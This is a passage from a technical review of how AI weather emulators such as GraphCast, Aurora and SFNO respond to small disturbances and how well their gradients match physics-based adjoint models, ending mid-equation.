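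The emulator and physics-based runs were not set up in exactly the same way. For the 2.5 km runs, Selz and Craig added the disturbances to a one-day ICON forecast, so that small-scale motions were already present. Aurora, GraphCast and GenCast need two input states, and only the later one contained the disturbance. Its absence from the earlier state probably matters little, since Pangu-Weather takes one state and Aurora two, and they behaved alike.

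In ICON at 2.5 km, DKE grew by about five orders of magnitude in the first 12 hours. DKE scales with the square of the wind differences, so those differences grew roughly 300-fold, from a thousandth of the usual initial uncertainty to about a third of it. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, the differences grew slowly from the start or shrank a little at first. GraphCast, NeuralGCM, FourCastNet and GenCast showed some fast initial growth, and GraphCast came closest to ICON.

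After about 48 hours, the differences grew at a similar rate in every model, doubling in roughly a day. This is good evidence that the emulators have learned the third stage.

Selz and Craig didn't stop at the growth rate. They scored six characteristics of the butterfly effect, each with its own measure:

| Characteristic | Measure | ICON | AI runs without fast growth | AI runs with fast growth |
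|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast initial growth | Growth rate of DKE over 12 hours | About five orders of magnitude at 2.5 km | Slow growth or a slight decrease | Faster growth, to very different degrees |
| Growth where it rains | Rainfall where DKE is in its top quarter, divided by rainfall where it is in its bottom quarter | Strong link | No comparable link | No comparable link |
| A pattern unlike that of ordinary forecast uncertainty | Correlation with the DKE map of ECMWF's operational ensemble | About 0.2 | Above 0.5 | Highly variable |
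| Growth at small scales first | Scale with the most DKE after 12 hours | Shifts from 500 km towards the smallest scales the model resolves | Shifts to larger scales | Some shift to smaller scales |
| Growth through divergent wind | Its share of the growth in the first day | Above 50% | 30–40% | Below 50%, variable |
| A limit to prediction | Whether smaller disturbances stop extending the forecast | Limit of 12–13 days | No limit | Limit of 15–17 days in the clearest cases |

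Divergent wind is the part of the wind that blows out of or into a region, like the outflow at the top of a thunderstorm, rather than around highs and lows. For the last row, Selz and Craig ran 45-day forecasts with ten sizes of disturbance, from 100% of the usual uncertainty down to 0.1%. They recorded when DKE reached a quarter of its eventual maximum in ICON, then compared how much shrinking the disturbance delayed that point at each end of the range. They didn't use the 2.5 km version of ICON here because it needed too much computing power.

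### Fast growth from rounding errors

The spread in GraphCast, NeuralGCM, FourCastNet and GenCast was evenly distributed noise with no close relation to rain. GraphCast would still look like a partial success if judged only by its growth rate. It would also do well on the limit to prediction, which was about 15 days, compared with 12 to 13 for ICON.

Much of this noise came from the hardware. Emulators usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), often with reduced numerical precision, and the rounding errors can be larger than a disturbance of 0.1%. Some GPU calculations also vary slightly from run to run, even with identical inputs. When Selz and Craig moved FourCastNet and NeuralGCM to an ordinary processor (CPU), the fast growth disappeared. In GraphCast, the spread fell by a factor of about five. Pangu-Weather gave the same result on both processors. Selz and Craig could not run Aurora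 or GenCast on a CPU.

On a CPU, the differences between GraphCast forecasts still grew quickly and reached a limit at about 17 days, so changing the processor would not by itself have shown that the growth was unphysical. The way the spread developed showed this. Between 12 and 72 hours, the small-scale differences stopped growing at a level at least ten times lower than the physical maximum, which is twice the energy of the weather itself at those scales. Only the part of the noise that happened to fall on large scales kept growing, and it eventually limited the forecast.

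Six measures are much better than one, but they are not independent. A single artefact, random noise at small scales, can produce fast growth, a peak at small scales, an unusual pattern and a limit to prediction. The location of the growth and the share of divergent wind are harder to match by accident because they depend on the physical process, and none of the AI models matched ICON on either.

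As another control in their own disturbance experiments, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran Pangu-Weather with the disturbance set to zero and confirmed that the spread stayed at exactly zero. This result rules out variation from run to run, but not rounding errors that depend on the input, which are the same in identical runs and differ when the inputs differ. Checking for those errors requires a second test, so they also ran the model at lower precision, and the spread grew noticeably faster.

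### Why the early growth is missing

The emulators without noise may be doing what their training rewards. Selz and Craig point out that errors in the atmospheric states used for training are about a thousand times larger than the disturbances in their test. A network trained on such data to minimise its average error should give nearly the same forecast for nearly the same input. If so, even a perfectly trained emulator would fail the test.

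Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing growth to a different property of the data, the absence of small and fast motions. They trained emulators on PlaSim, a simplified climate model whose output contains no observation errors. The emulators still lacked the butterfly effect, although PlaSim has it.

They then used the two-scale Lorenz 96 equations, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at intervals of ten solver steps, forecast well but had no butterfly effect. In networks of the same design given every variable at every step, disturbances grew rapidly and their growth depended on their size, much as in the equations. These networks' forecast errors were also about seven times larger than those of the first group.

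These results suggest that observation error is not the only cause. But the two explanations may be more similar than they appear, because in both, one input is compatible with many small-scale states and the network learns something like their average effect.

The four Pangu-Weather networks allow a similar comparison on real weather. As the time step shortened from 24 hours to 1, the growth of tiny disturbances went from slow to rapid and approached the growth in ICON. The range of useful forecasts shrank from 9.3 days to 2.0. However, the fastest early growth in the 1-hour network did not necessarily occur where it rained, the smallest scales gained more variance than physical growth allows, and some of the growth at high latitudes came from numerical instability. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim that it is the real butterfly effect.

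They also warn against treating a physics-based model as the final standard, because the emulator may have learned a different but valid way to forecast. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more on this question, which also bears on emulator-based claims of predictability beyond two weeks. Observations cannot settle the question directly, because there is only one atmosphere and nobody can measure its state to within 0.1% of today's uncertainty. For the first hours, the evidence favors ICON. The disturbance's growth in ICON follows from equations that include moist convection, appears at four resolutions, and agrees with other physics-based models. An emulator's training data could plausibly explain why it lacks this early growth.

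### Emulators that generate their own spread

Newer emulators produce many different forecasts from one initial state by adding random numbers inside the network. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them (GenCast, FourCastNet 3, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS and the stochastic version of NeuralGCM) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It used 50 forecasts from each and the same starting date as Selz and Craig.

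The spread in the emulators came from their own random numbers, whereas ECMWF's ensemble started from varied initial states, so this is not strictly a paired test. In all four emulators, the peak of the spread moved to larger scales over time, as it should. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the emulators reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales poorly, but the evidence for this is mostly from NeuralGCM. At wavelengths of about 400 km, the other three began with as much spread as ECMWF's ensemble, whose spread was already at its maximum, so there was no growth to test. NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth as much, and its spread did not grow.

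Their results on kinetic energy are more informative. In the atmosphere, energy passes on balance from smaller to larger scales. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS all had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but transferred it between scales incorrectly. Energy at small scales built up in GenCast and AIFS-ENS, whereas it declined in ECMWF's ensemble. NeuralGCM reproduced the transfer best, probably because it solves the equations for large-scale flow, but it had too little energy at small scales. A realistic snapshot of the atmosphere is therefore weak evidence that a model simulates the underlying process realistically.

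### Realistic weather from a picture of a cat

*Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* reports a more extreme version of this problem. The researchers replaced all of Aurora's weather inputs with a picture of a cat, keeping only the fixed maps of land, soil and terrain. Within about 50 six-hour steps, or 12 days, Aurora produced realistic weather that followed the seasons. It also recovered from pure random noise, as did SFNO, but GraphCast and AIFS did not. Pangu-Weather removed much of the noise added to a real weather state but ended in an unrealistic state.

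Aurora wasn't simply replaying its training data. Five runs from different random noise produced five different sequences of weather. The researchers also compared Aurora's forecasts with the training data for the same time of year, and found that the closest match was hardly closer than the second closest. This rules out copying whole days, but Aurora could still have assembled a map from pieces of several days.

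The date also strongly influenced the forecasts. When the researchers gave Aurora and AIFS the weather of 1 January with the date of 1 June, both forecasts moved to June conditions within days.

A cat has no physically correct forecast, so the weather that Aurora produced from one must come from a general tendency to turn any input into something like the states in its training data. The same tendency could also produce realistic weather after an experimenter inserts an unusual disturbance. A realistic map is therefore compatible with two explanations: the network may have computed the consequences of the disturbance, or it may have removed the disturbance and forecast ordinary weather.

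The evidence must come from how the response depends on the disturbance, including its place, timing, direction and size. By this standard, Pangu-Weather's response to a low without wind is stronger evidence than the regrowth of sea ice in ECMWF's emulator. Running the same disturbance in a physics-based model makes the distinction easier, because if the network erases the disturbance, the difference between its disturbed and undisturbed forecasts will shrink where the physics-based model's grows.

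### Warm patches of sea

An experimenter can also disturb a boundary condition instead of the initial state. A boundary condition is supplied to the model from outside throughout the run. Climate scientists do this by warming one patch of sea at a time in a model and measuring the change in the radiation entering and leaving the top of the atmosphere. These experiments show how the pattern of ocean warming affects the climate.

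*Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes, 2025) applied the method to three versions of the climate emulator ACE, but could compare the results with physics-based models only qualitatively. If an emulator trained on ERA5 disagrees with a climate model, either could be wrong.

In *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity. They trained ACE2 on a simulation of 1970–2020 by EAMv3, a physics-based atmosphere model from the US Department of Energy. They then warmed and cooled the same 109 patches of sea by up to 2 K in both models. Any disagreement beyond random variation was therefore an error in ACE2's imitation of EAMv3.

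The undisturbed ACE2 run had a bias of 1.8 W/m² in global radiation, but most of it cancelled when Wu and colleagues subtracted that run from the disturbed ones. The maps of the response agreed well for the three patches they examined closely. This agreement is impressive for disturbances absent from the training data, especially since ACE2 doesn't predict clouds, which cause much of the response.

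The global average is harder to get right, because large regional increases and decreases nearly cancel. It changed by less than 0.5 W/m² for each of the three patches, and ACE2 was off by 0.4 for one of them. For every patch, Wu and colleagues calculated a sensitivity,

$$S = \frac{R_{\text{warm}} - R_{\text{cold}}}{2\,\Delta T},$$

where $R$ is the global average of net radiation and $\Delta T$ is the patch's warming averaged over the whole ice-free ocean, about 0.016 K in the tropics. Dividing by such a small number magnifies the natural variation between years, which is about 0.2 W/m². With ten-year runs, the uncertainty in $S$ is

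$$\frac{0.2\sqrt{2/10}}{2 \times 0.016} \approx 3\ \mathrm{W/m^2/K},$$

and the uncertainty in the difference between the two models is $\sqrt{2}$ times larger, about 4. Wu and colleagues counted only differences above twice that value as significant.

The two sensitivity maps had a correlation of 0.53. Even a perfect emulator would score below 1, because both maps contain random variation, but many of the errors in the tropics were significant. The largest were in the northeastern tropical Pacific, where warming some patches increased net radiation in ACE2 but not in EAMv3. Testing only the three patches would have missed most of these errors.

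Wu and colleagues suspect that 51 years of sea temperatures contain too few different patterns to determine the response to each patch, but they have not tested this by training on more varied data. Missing variables are another possible cause. *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators* (Falasca, 2025) uses a simplified system to study why emulators are often poor at predicting responses to outside changes. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, models in that study that lacked some of the system's variables failed to reproduce such responses.

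As a further check, Wu and colleagues added up the patch responses to reconstruct each model's own radiation history for 1970–2020. Both reconstructions captured the trend reasonably well, even though some of ACE2's sensitivities were wrong. Historical warming affects many patches at once, so errors in single patches can offset one another. ACE2 can complete the standard set of experiments in 2.3 days, compared with 331 days for the physics-based model, but Wu and colleagues do not yet recommend it as a replacement for these experiments when it is trained this way.

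## Emulator gradients compared with physical adjoint models

To map how sea temperature affects radiation, Wu and colleagues had to run ACE2 separately for every patch of sea. A gradient provides this kind of information for all inputs at once. It gives the rate at which one chosen number in the forecast, such as the average wind over a region, changes with each number in the starting state. Meteorologists call this the sensitivity of the forecast quantity. In *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, Doyle and Lloveras (2026) list deciding where to take extra observations as one of its uses.

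Some physics-based models can also produce sensitivities, using a companion program called an adjoint model. Researchers can check an emulator's gradient against these sensitivities, which cover the responses to millions of tiny interventions on the input instead of a handful of large ones.

### From a disturbance to a gradient

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a forecast model that turns a starting state $x_0$ into a forecast $x_t = \mathcal{M}(x_0)$. For a small disturbance $\delta x_0$, a Taylor expansion gives

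$$\mathcal{M}(x_0 + \delta x_0) = \mathcal{M}(x_0) + \mathbf{M}\,\delta x_0 + \text{terms of order } \|\delta x_0\|^2,$$

where $\mathbf{M}$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of every forecast value with respect to every starting value. Dropping the higher-order terms leaves the tangent-linear model,

$$\delta x_t = \mathbf{M}\,\delta x_0,$$

which carries a small change in the input forward to a change in the forecast.

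Now choose a single number $J$ that depends on the forecast, and let $g$ be its gradient with respect to $x_t$. The disturbance changes $J$ by

$$\delta J = g^T \delta x_t = g^T \mathbf{M}\,\delta x_0 = (\mathbf{M}^T g)^T \delta x_0.$$

The gradient of $J$ with respect to the starting state is therefore $\mathbf{M}^T g$. The adjoint model is the multiplication by $\mathbf{M}^T$.

For a forecast of $n$ steps, $\mathbf{M} = \mathbf{M}_n \cdots \mathbf{M}_2 \mathbf{M}_1$. Transposing a product reverses its order, so $\mathbf{M}^T = \mathbf{M}_1^T \mathbf{M}_2^T \cdots \mathbf{M}_n^T$, and the adjoint starts at the last step and works back to the first. It carries only sensitivities backward and does not reconstruct yesterday's weather from today's.

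The layers of a neural network also form a chain of steps. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, multiplies $g$ by the transposed matrix of each layer in turn, from the output back towards the input. Training uses the results to adjust the network's weights. Holding the weights fixed and continuing to the input gives exactly $\mathbf{M}^T g$, the emulator's own adjoint applied to $g$. In *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) match the machine-learning term "Jacobian-vector product" to the meteorological term "tangent-linear model", and "vector-Jacobian product" to "adjoint".

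For a physics-based model, someone has to write the adjoint by hand and decide how to treat processes that switch on and off. *Atmospheric Predictability from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) calls this work tedious and expensive. With an emulator, computing the gradient takes a few lines of code. Nvidia's SFNO takes 73 quantities on a quarter-degree grid as input, or about 76 million numbers. Disturbing them one at a time would take 76 million forecasts, but one backward pass gives the sensitivity of $J$ to all of them.

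### Two checks that test only the calculation

Programmers have two standard checks for mistakes in this code, and Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, applied both to GraphCast. One compares the tangent-linear model with an actual disturbance of size $\alpha$ in a direction $p$:

$$\Psi(\alpha) = \frac{\|\mathcal{M}(x + \alpha p) - \mathcal{M}(x)\|}{\|\mathbf{M}\,\alpha p\|} = 1 + O(\alpha).$$

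The ratio should approach 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks, until rounding errors take over. The other check uses two random vectors, $\delta x$ and $\lambda$:

$$\langle \mathbf{M}\,\delta x, \lambda \rangle = \langle \delta x, \mathbf{M}^T \lambda \rangle.$$

Both sides are the same number, computed once with the tangent-linear model and once with the adjoint. In GraphCast, both were about 2,679,547,284.519 and agreed to 15 digits.

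Both sides of each comparison come from the same network, and neither formula contains anything about the real atmosphere, so GraphCast would pass even with random weights.

In *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025) show that a model's gradients can accurately predict changes in its own output and still disagree with physics-based models. They studied cBottle, which generates an atmospheric state for a given date and pattern of sea temperature. Its gradients predicted year-to-year changes in its global radiation balance with a typical error of only 0.07 W/m², but its sensitivity to temperatures in the Pacific was 10 to 100 times larger than in physics-based models. They suspect that cBottle relies heavily on the date, which would make its sensitivity to sea temperature misleading on its own.

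### A perfect forecaster with the wrong sensitivity

A small example shows how a network can forecast perfectly and still have the wrong gradient. Suppose a system has two variables, and the next value of the first one is

$$x_1' = x_1 + 0.5\,x_2.$$

The correct sensitivity of $x_1'$ to $(x_1, x_2)$ is $(1, 0.5)$. Suppose also that in the training data $x_2$ always equals $2x_1$. Then $x_1' = x_1 + 0.5 \times 2x_1 = 2x_1$, and an emulator that has learned $x_1' = 2x_1$ makes no errors on the training data or on new data from the same source, but its sensitivity is $(2, 0)$.

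| Disturbance to $(x_1, x_2)$ | True change in $x_1'$ | Change in the emulator |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

The emulator is right about disturbances that keep $x_2 = 2x_1$ and wrong about all others. It passes both checks on its gradient.

Every rule $x_1' = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 2$ fits the data equally well. A network's design and starting weights determine which one it learns. Gradient descent from zero weights would reach $(0.4, 0.8)$, which gives $x_2$ too much influence instead of too little.

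The atmosphere has many such relationships. Outside the tropics, the pressure pattern nearly determines the wind, and the temperature and humidity of the air below a pressure surface determine the surface's height. Some of these relationships are only approximate, so enough data could in principle separate the influence of one variable from that of another. But the departures are small, and getting their effects wrong increases a network's training loss only slightly.

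### Cyclone Xynthia

*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) compares SFNO's gradients with those of a physical adjoint for Xynthia, a storm that struck western Europe at the end of February 2010 and killed more than 50 people. Two of the researchers had already published sensitivities for this storm in 2014, using the adjoint of the US Navy's regional model COAMPS.

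The forecast quantity was the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay after 36 hours,

$$KE = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (u_i^2 + v_i^2),$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the eastward and northward winds at each of $N$ grid points. SFNO reaches 36 hours in six steps, and backpropagation ran through all of them.

The two sets of maps were very similar. In both models, the storm's winds depended most on a narrow filament of moist air stretching from the Azores towards Portugal. More moisture in the filament, and less on either side, would have strengthened the winds 36 hours later. Both models also had an S-shaped band of sensitivity to the north–south wind off Portugal. SFNO's patterns were smoother, with lower peaks. As the lead time grew from 24 to 48 hours, its sensitivities to the height of pressure surfaces moved west, as expected where weather travels east.

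SFNO's forecast also depended on conditions high in the atmosphere, and Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason why these should affect low-level winds 36 hours later.

SFNO was also far more sensitive to the height of pressure surfaces than to any other variable, as it was in two typhoons. This result can't be compared directly with COAMPS, which calculates these heights from its other variables. One interpretation, suggested by the two-variable example, is that SFNO gives height some of the influence that belongs to temperature and moisture. It could do so without making its forecasts worse because height and temperature vary together so closely.

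The researchers then disturbed SFNO's starting state along its own gradient, by amounts comparable to the uncertainty in real observations. Adding the disturbance raised the kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s², and subtracting it lowered the energy by as much. This symmetry shows that the gradient describes SFNO's behaviour well over 36 hours, but it is another check of SFNO against itself. The comparison with COAMPS is more informative, and it shows that surface pressure changed less in SFNO.

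Baño-Medina and colleagues call their comparison purely qualitative. SFNO started from ERA5 and COAMPS from a US analysis. The models had different grids and vertical levels, one used relative humidity and the other specific humidity, and the kinetic energy in COAMPS included vertical motion. Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data, although it made up only 0.01% of the samples. Still, a network is unlikely to produce by chance a pattern as specific as a filament in the right place with opposite signs on its flanks.

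### A gust in the jet stream

Tian and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in 2024. They compared GraphCast and NeuralGCM with MPAS-A, a physics-based model from the US, over 6 hours.

The forward test changed the west–east wind at a single point in the core of a jet stream, at the 250 hPa level. In both GraphCast and MPAS-A, the effect spread downstream like a Rossby wave, but its strength and reach differed between the models, and it had opposite signs in the jet core. GraphCast also kept a strong response at the original point, extending above and below it, while MPAS-A had none there. In a jet of 50 m/s, air travels about 1,100 km in 6 hours, so the disturbance should have moved away from that point.

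The backward test measured what the temperature at that point depended on 6 hours earlier. In MPAS-A it depended on temperatures upstream. In GraphCast the only earlier temperature that mattered was the one at the point itself. GraphCast's sensitivity to wind did extend upstream and was similar in pattern and size to MPAS-A's, but it was noisy at many heights. Its sensitivity to humidity was about ten times larger than in MPAS-A, mostly above the 250 hPa level. NeuralGCM, the hybrid model, had more realistic upstream patterns but also noise at several heights, especially in temperature.

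GraphCast's design may explain the response that stays in place. Its network computes a change, $h(x)$, which the model adds to the current state, so

$$N(x) = x + h(x), \qquad \mathbf{M} = \mathbf{I} + \mathbf{H},$$

where $\mathbf{H}$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$. The identity matrix $\mathbf{I}$ leaves every disturbance exactly where it was, and $\mathbf{H}$ has to cancel it. To forecast well, the network must do this for the smooth patterns in ERA5. But ERA5 contains no gusts confined to a single grid point, so training hardly penalises a failure to cancel one. Tian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

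The reference adjoint, from MPAS-A, was also incomplete. It covers the flow of air but leaves out convection, clouds and radiation, through which humidity has much of its effect. GraphCast's gradient includes all of them, so these omissions may explain some of the tenfold difference. The units may also contribute, because the air above 250 hPa holds very little water vapour, and a sensitivity per gram of vapour can be large there even if no realistic change in humidity would matter.

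### Why the two weather studies seem to disagree

| | Xynthia | Jet stream |
|---|---|---|
| Emulator | SFNO | GraphCast and NeuralGCM |
| Lead time | 36 hours | 6 hours |
| Forecast quantity | Kinetic energy averaged over the Bay of Biscay | Temperature at one point |
| Reference | COAMPS adjoint, including moist processes | MPAS-A adjoint, air flow only |
| Comparison | Maps, by eye | Maps, by eye |

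The forecast quantity is probably the most important difference. Averaging over the Bay of Biscay box's 500 or so grid points cancels noise that varies from point to point, while a single-point target keeps all of it. Lead time may also matter. GraphCast covers 6 hours in a single step, so the part of the response that stays in place is most visible at that lead time.

The two studies' results are also more alike than their conclusions. Both found broadly correct patterns upstream and signals high in the atmosphere with no physical explanation. The large-scale pattern is the easier part to get right. Penny (2026) showed a purely linear statistical model propagating a train of Rossby waves across the North Atlantic in the talk *Data Assimilation in the era of the AI revolution*.

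Neither team tried the other's forecast quantity, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes. Computing the gradient of a single-point temperature in SFNO would be an easy first step. However, a disagreement between an emulator and its reference physical adjoint could still come from any differences in their variables, grids or starting states.

### A matched reference

The convection experiment by Chen and colleagues removes this ambiguity because the networks learned from the same simulation that supplied the reference. The simulated fluid is two-dimensional and three times as wide as it is high. The researchers trained all four networks on the same 50 runs, with the same error measure and training schedule, and tested them on 20 new runs.

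The forecast quantity was the average temperature in a small target region 20 steps ahead. According to the adjoint, this temperature depended on a long band of fluid upstream, along the edge of a plume that later drifted into the region. The best network, IFactFormer-RB, reproduced this band. In the Swin Transformer, the band broke up into patches of mixed sign, and the sensitivities were too strong near the target and nearly absent along much of the fluid's path.

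Chen and colleagues measured the agreement between a network's gradient $\hat{g}$ and the adjoint's gradient $g$ in two ways:

$$E = \frac{\|\hat{g} - g\|}{\|g\|}, \qquad C = \frac{\langle \hat{g}, g \rangle}{\|\hat{g}\|\,\|g\|}.$$

The relative error $E$ is 0 for a perfect match. The cosine similarity $C$ compares the patterns of the two gradients regardless of their overall size. It is 1 for identical patterns and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

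| Network | Rank as a forecaster | Mean relative error $E$ | Mean cosine similarity $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | Nearly 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | Nearly 2 | 0.3 |

A gradient of zero everywhere would have a relative error of exactly 1. By this measure, three of the four networks did worse than a claim that the starting state has no effect at all. The two measures together also indicate how large the gradients were. If $r$ is the size of the network's gradient relative to the adjoint's, then

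$$E^2 = 1 + r^2 - 2rC.$$

With $E = 2$ and $C = 0.3$, $r$ is about 2. The Swin Transformer and FNO therefore had not only the wrong pattern but also sensitivities roughly twice as strong as they should have been. (This is a rough figure, because it combines averages.)

The errors also mattered for disturbances of ordinary size. Chen and colleagues gave the same set of disturbances to the simulation and to each network. The adjoint predicted the simulation's response well for all but the largest disturbances, so the linear approximation does not explain the networks' much larger errors. The Swin Transformer had the largest errors at every size of disturbance. Although its forecasts were accurate, it would have been a poor guide to how uncertainty in the starting state spreads.

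All four networks had the same training data and reference, so the differences between their gradients must come from the networks themselves. The best network shows that training on forecasts alone can produce a fairly good gradient. Chen and colleagues suggest that some designs break up the pathways along which disturbances travel, but they haven't tested this by changing one part of a design at a time.

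The ranking may not hold for weather emulators. FNO did badly here, yet the gradients of its descendant SFNO looked realistic for Xynthia. Either the design works better on the atmosphere, or comparing maps by eye is too imprecise to reveal the problem.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, ran a smaller matched test on the three-variable model that Edward Lorenz published in 1963. The model's state circles one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Their network forecast the state with an R² of 0.9999, and the equations gave the exact tangent-linear model at every point. The network's sensitivities were least accurate on the lobes, where its forecasts were most accurate. Errors hardly grow there, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well. The forecasts were somewhat worse in the unstable region between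 the lobes, but the sensitivities were better.

This contrast may come partly from the measure, again a cosine. Between the lobes, disturbances grow mainly in one direction, so a network that gets that direction right scores well even if the rest is wrong.

### El Niño, without an adjoint

Most forecasting problems have no matched adjoint. Chen and colleagues propose three substitutes and apply them to CTEFNet, a network that forecasts El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. CTEFNet takes 12 months of ocean and atmosphere data and predicts an index of Pacific sea temperature for the next 24 months.

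As a first substitute, they checked whether the gradients were robust across events. They averaged the gradients for 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021 and kept only the places where the average was statistically significant. Leaving out any one of the three strongest events made little difference. The pattern was roughly reversed for La Niña, the opposite phase.

Robustness rules out a chance result from one unusual winter, but an emulator can still make the same mistake every time, as it does in the two-variable example, where its sensitivity is always $(2, 0)$.

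They also tested the gradient against finite disturbances by changing sea temperature and wind in three regions, following the patterns observed in each event. CTEFNet's forecast changed by almost exactly the amount its gradient predicted. But all four convection networks passed this kind of test too, so it shows only that the gradient describes the network reliably.

Only the comparison with known precursors bears on the physics. From about nine months ahead, a warmer eastern Pacific, stronger westerly winds over the tropical Pacific and a cooler tropical North Atlantic each raised the predicted index. These effects match what climate scientists know about how El Niño develops. But scientists identified some of these precursors partly from correlations in past data, and a network that had learned only the correlations would reproduce those precursors too. Chen and colleagues therefore describe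 the result as consistent with established dynamics, not as direct validation.

CTEFNet learned from simulations by 18 climate models, so researchers could run a stronger test by warming the same patch of ocean in one of those models and comparing its response with CTEFNet's.

Laloyaux and colleagues similarly relied on known physics when studying GraphDOP, an experimental ECMWF model that learns directly from observations instead of a reanalysis. In November 2022, the remains of Hurricane Martin crossed the Atlantic to Ireland. GraphDOP's 24-hour forecast of Irish surface pressure depended on satellite measurements of humidity just west of Ireland, while its 48- and 72-hour forecasts depended on measurements farther west.

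They also computed gradients of the forecast temperature on Kerguelen, an island in the Southern Ocean, at different stages of training. This comes close to the missing control with an untrained network. The temperature's sensitivities to satellite measurements were small after 1,500 training steps, but after 50,000 they had a clear pattern, with the largest values to the west, where the island's weather comes from. The network's design limited how far the sensitivities could reach, but the emphasis on the west must have come from the data.

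### Do emulators suppress growing errors?

Penny argues that the faults in emulator gradients are a direct consequence of how developers train most emulators. A network that minimises its mean squared error learns the average outcome for each input, $f(X) = E[Y \mid X]$. By the law of total variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)],$$

so the network's forecasts vary less than real weather, by exactly the amount that the input leaves undetermined. Penny concludes that such networks have a "dead" Jacobian (the matrix $\mathbf{M}$). It would preserve slow, large-scale patterns and suppress the disturbances that should grow. The talk names GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet as examples, and exempts hybrids that solve the equations of motion.

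The equation is a theorem, but the conclusion about gradients doesn't follow from it without a further step. Suppose the recorded state $x$ differs from the true state by a random error $\varepsilon$ that is independent of $x$. The best forecast is then an average over the possible true states, and so is its gradient:

$$f(x) = E[\mathcal{M}(x + \varepsilon)], \qquad \nabla f(x) = E[\nabla \mathcal{M}(x + \varepsilon)].$$

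This averaging removes more of the true response the faster that response changes with the state. If the response varies like $\sin(kx)$ and the error is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging multiplies the response by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. For $k\sigma = 0.3$, 96% of the response remains, and for $k\sigma = 3$, about 1%. Training towards the average should therefore remove growth that depends on details too small for the data to capture, and keep most of the growth in large weather systems. Selz and Craig found roughly this pattern, with the explosive growth in thunderstorms missing and the slower growth after two days realistic.

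Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, tested the slower growth in a setting where it has practical consequences. Forecast centres estimate the current state of the atmosphere by data assimilation: every few hours, they correct a short forecast with new observations. To know how far a temperature reading should also change the wind nearby, they run an ensemble of slightly different forecasts and calculate how the variables vary together. If $\mathbf{P}_0$ is the covariance matrix of the differences at the start, then for small differences the matrix at the end of the forecast is

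$$\mathbf{P}_t \approx \mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{P}_0\,\mathbf{M}^T.$$

A model with a dead Jacobian would produce covariances that shrink and lose their structure.

Toedtli and colleagues ran two versions of an assimilation system for a month, updating every 6 hours with real observations from weather balloons, aircraft and satellites. The physics-based model MPAS produced the main forecast in both versions, but the 20 ensemble forecasts came from MPAS in one and GraphCast in the other. After each update, the researchers shifted the ensemble so that its average matched the main estimate. GraphCast therefore contributed only the differences between ensemble members, so any change in the results had to come from those differences.

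The GraphCast and MPAS ensembles had very similar spread at most levels. Assimilation systems usually enlarge the spread artificially after each update to stop it from shrinking, and earlier systems based on emulators had needed extra enlargement. The best settings for this enlargement were identical for GraphCast and MPAS. Each update still removes some spread, so GraphCast must have regrown it between updates, about 120 times in a row. Random noise could also maintain the spread, but it would make the corrections worse, and the main forecast was slightly more accurate at most levels with GraphCast's ensemble than with the MPAS ensemble.

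The exception was the top of the model, where errors grew after about two days. The researchers had to extrapolate GraphCast's output there because its highest level is at 50 hPa. They also mention the unexplained sensitivities that the Xynthia and jet-stream studies found at high levels, but they have not isolated the cause.

To examine the structure more closely, they calculated the effect of a single temperature observation over the North Pacific that was 1 K warmer than the forecast. The observation changed the winds at and above its height similarly in both ensembles, consistent with the balance between temperature and wind. MPAS also produced a weak opposite circulation below that height, but GraphCast did not.

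This is strong evidence against the claim that GraphCast suppresses growing disturbances in general. An earlier experiment, reported in *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, had suggested otherwise. Its assimilation system, which used only surface-pressure observations, worked well with a physics-based model but broke down with emulators. Toedtli and colleagues regard that breakdown as the exception, since several other groups have also run stable systems with emulators. Their own system also had far more observations to constrain it than the earlier one, and a physics-based model supplied the main forecast. However, MPAS was a fairly modest reference because it ran on a 120 km grid, much coarser than those of the models that forecast centres use.

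The result does not show that GraphCast's gradients are correct. Toedtli and colleagues set all correlations to zero beyond 1,200 km horizontally and 6 km vertically, as is normal with a small ensemble, and this removes some of the noise that Tian and colleagues saw at distant heights. More importantly, the members of an ensemble differ from one another in mostly realistic ways. In the two-variable example, this means that their differences are multiples of $(1, 2)$. If the differences in $x_1$ have variance $s^2$, the variance of the forecast is

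$$(1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2)^2 s^2 = 4s^2$$

in the true system, and

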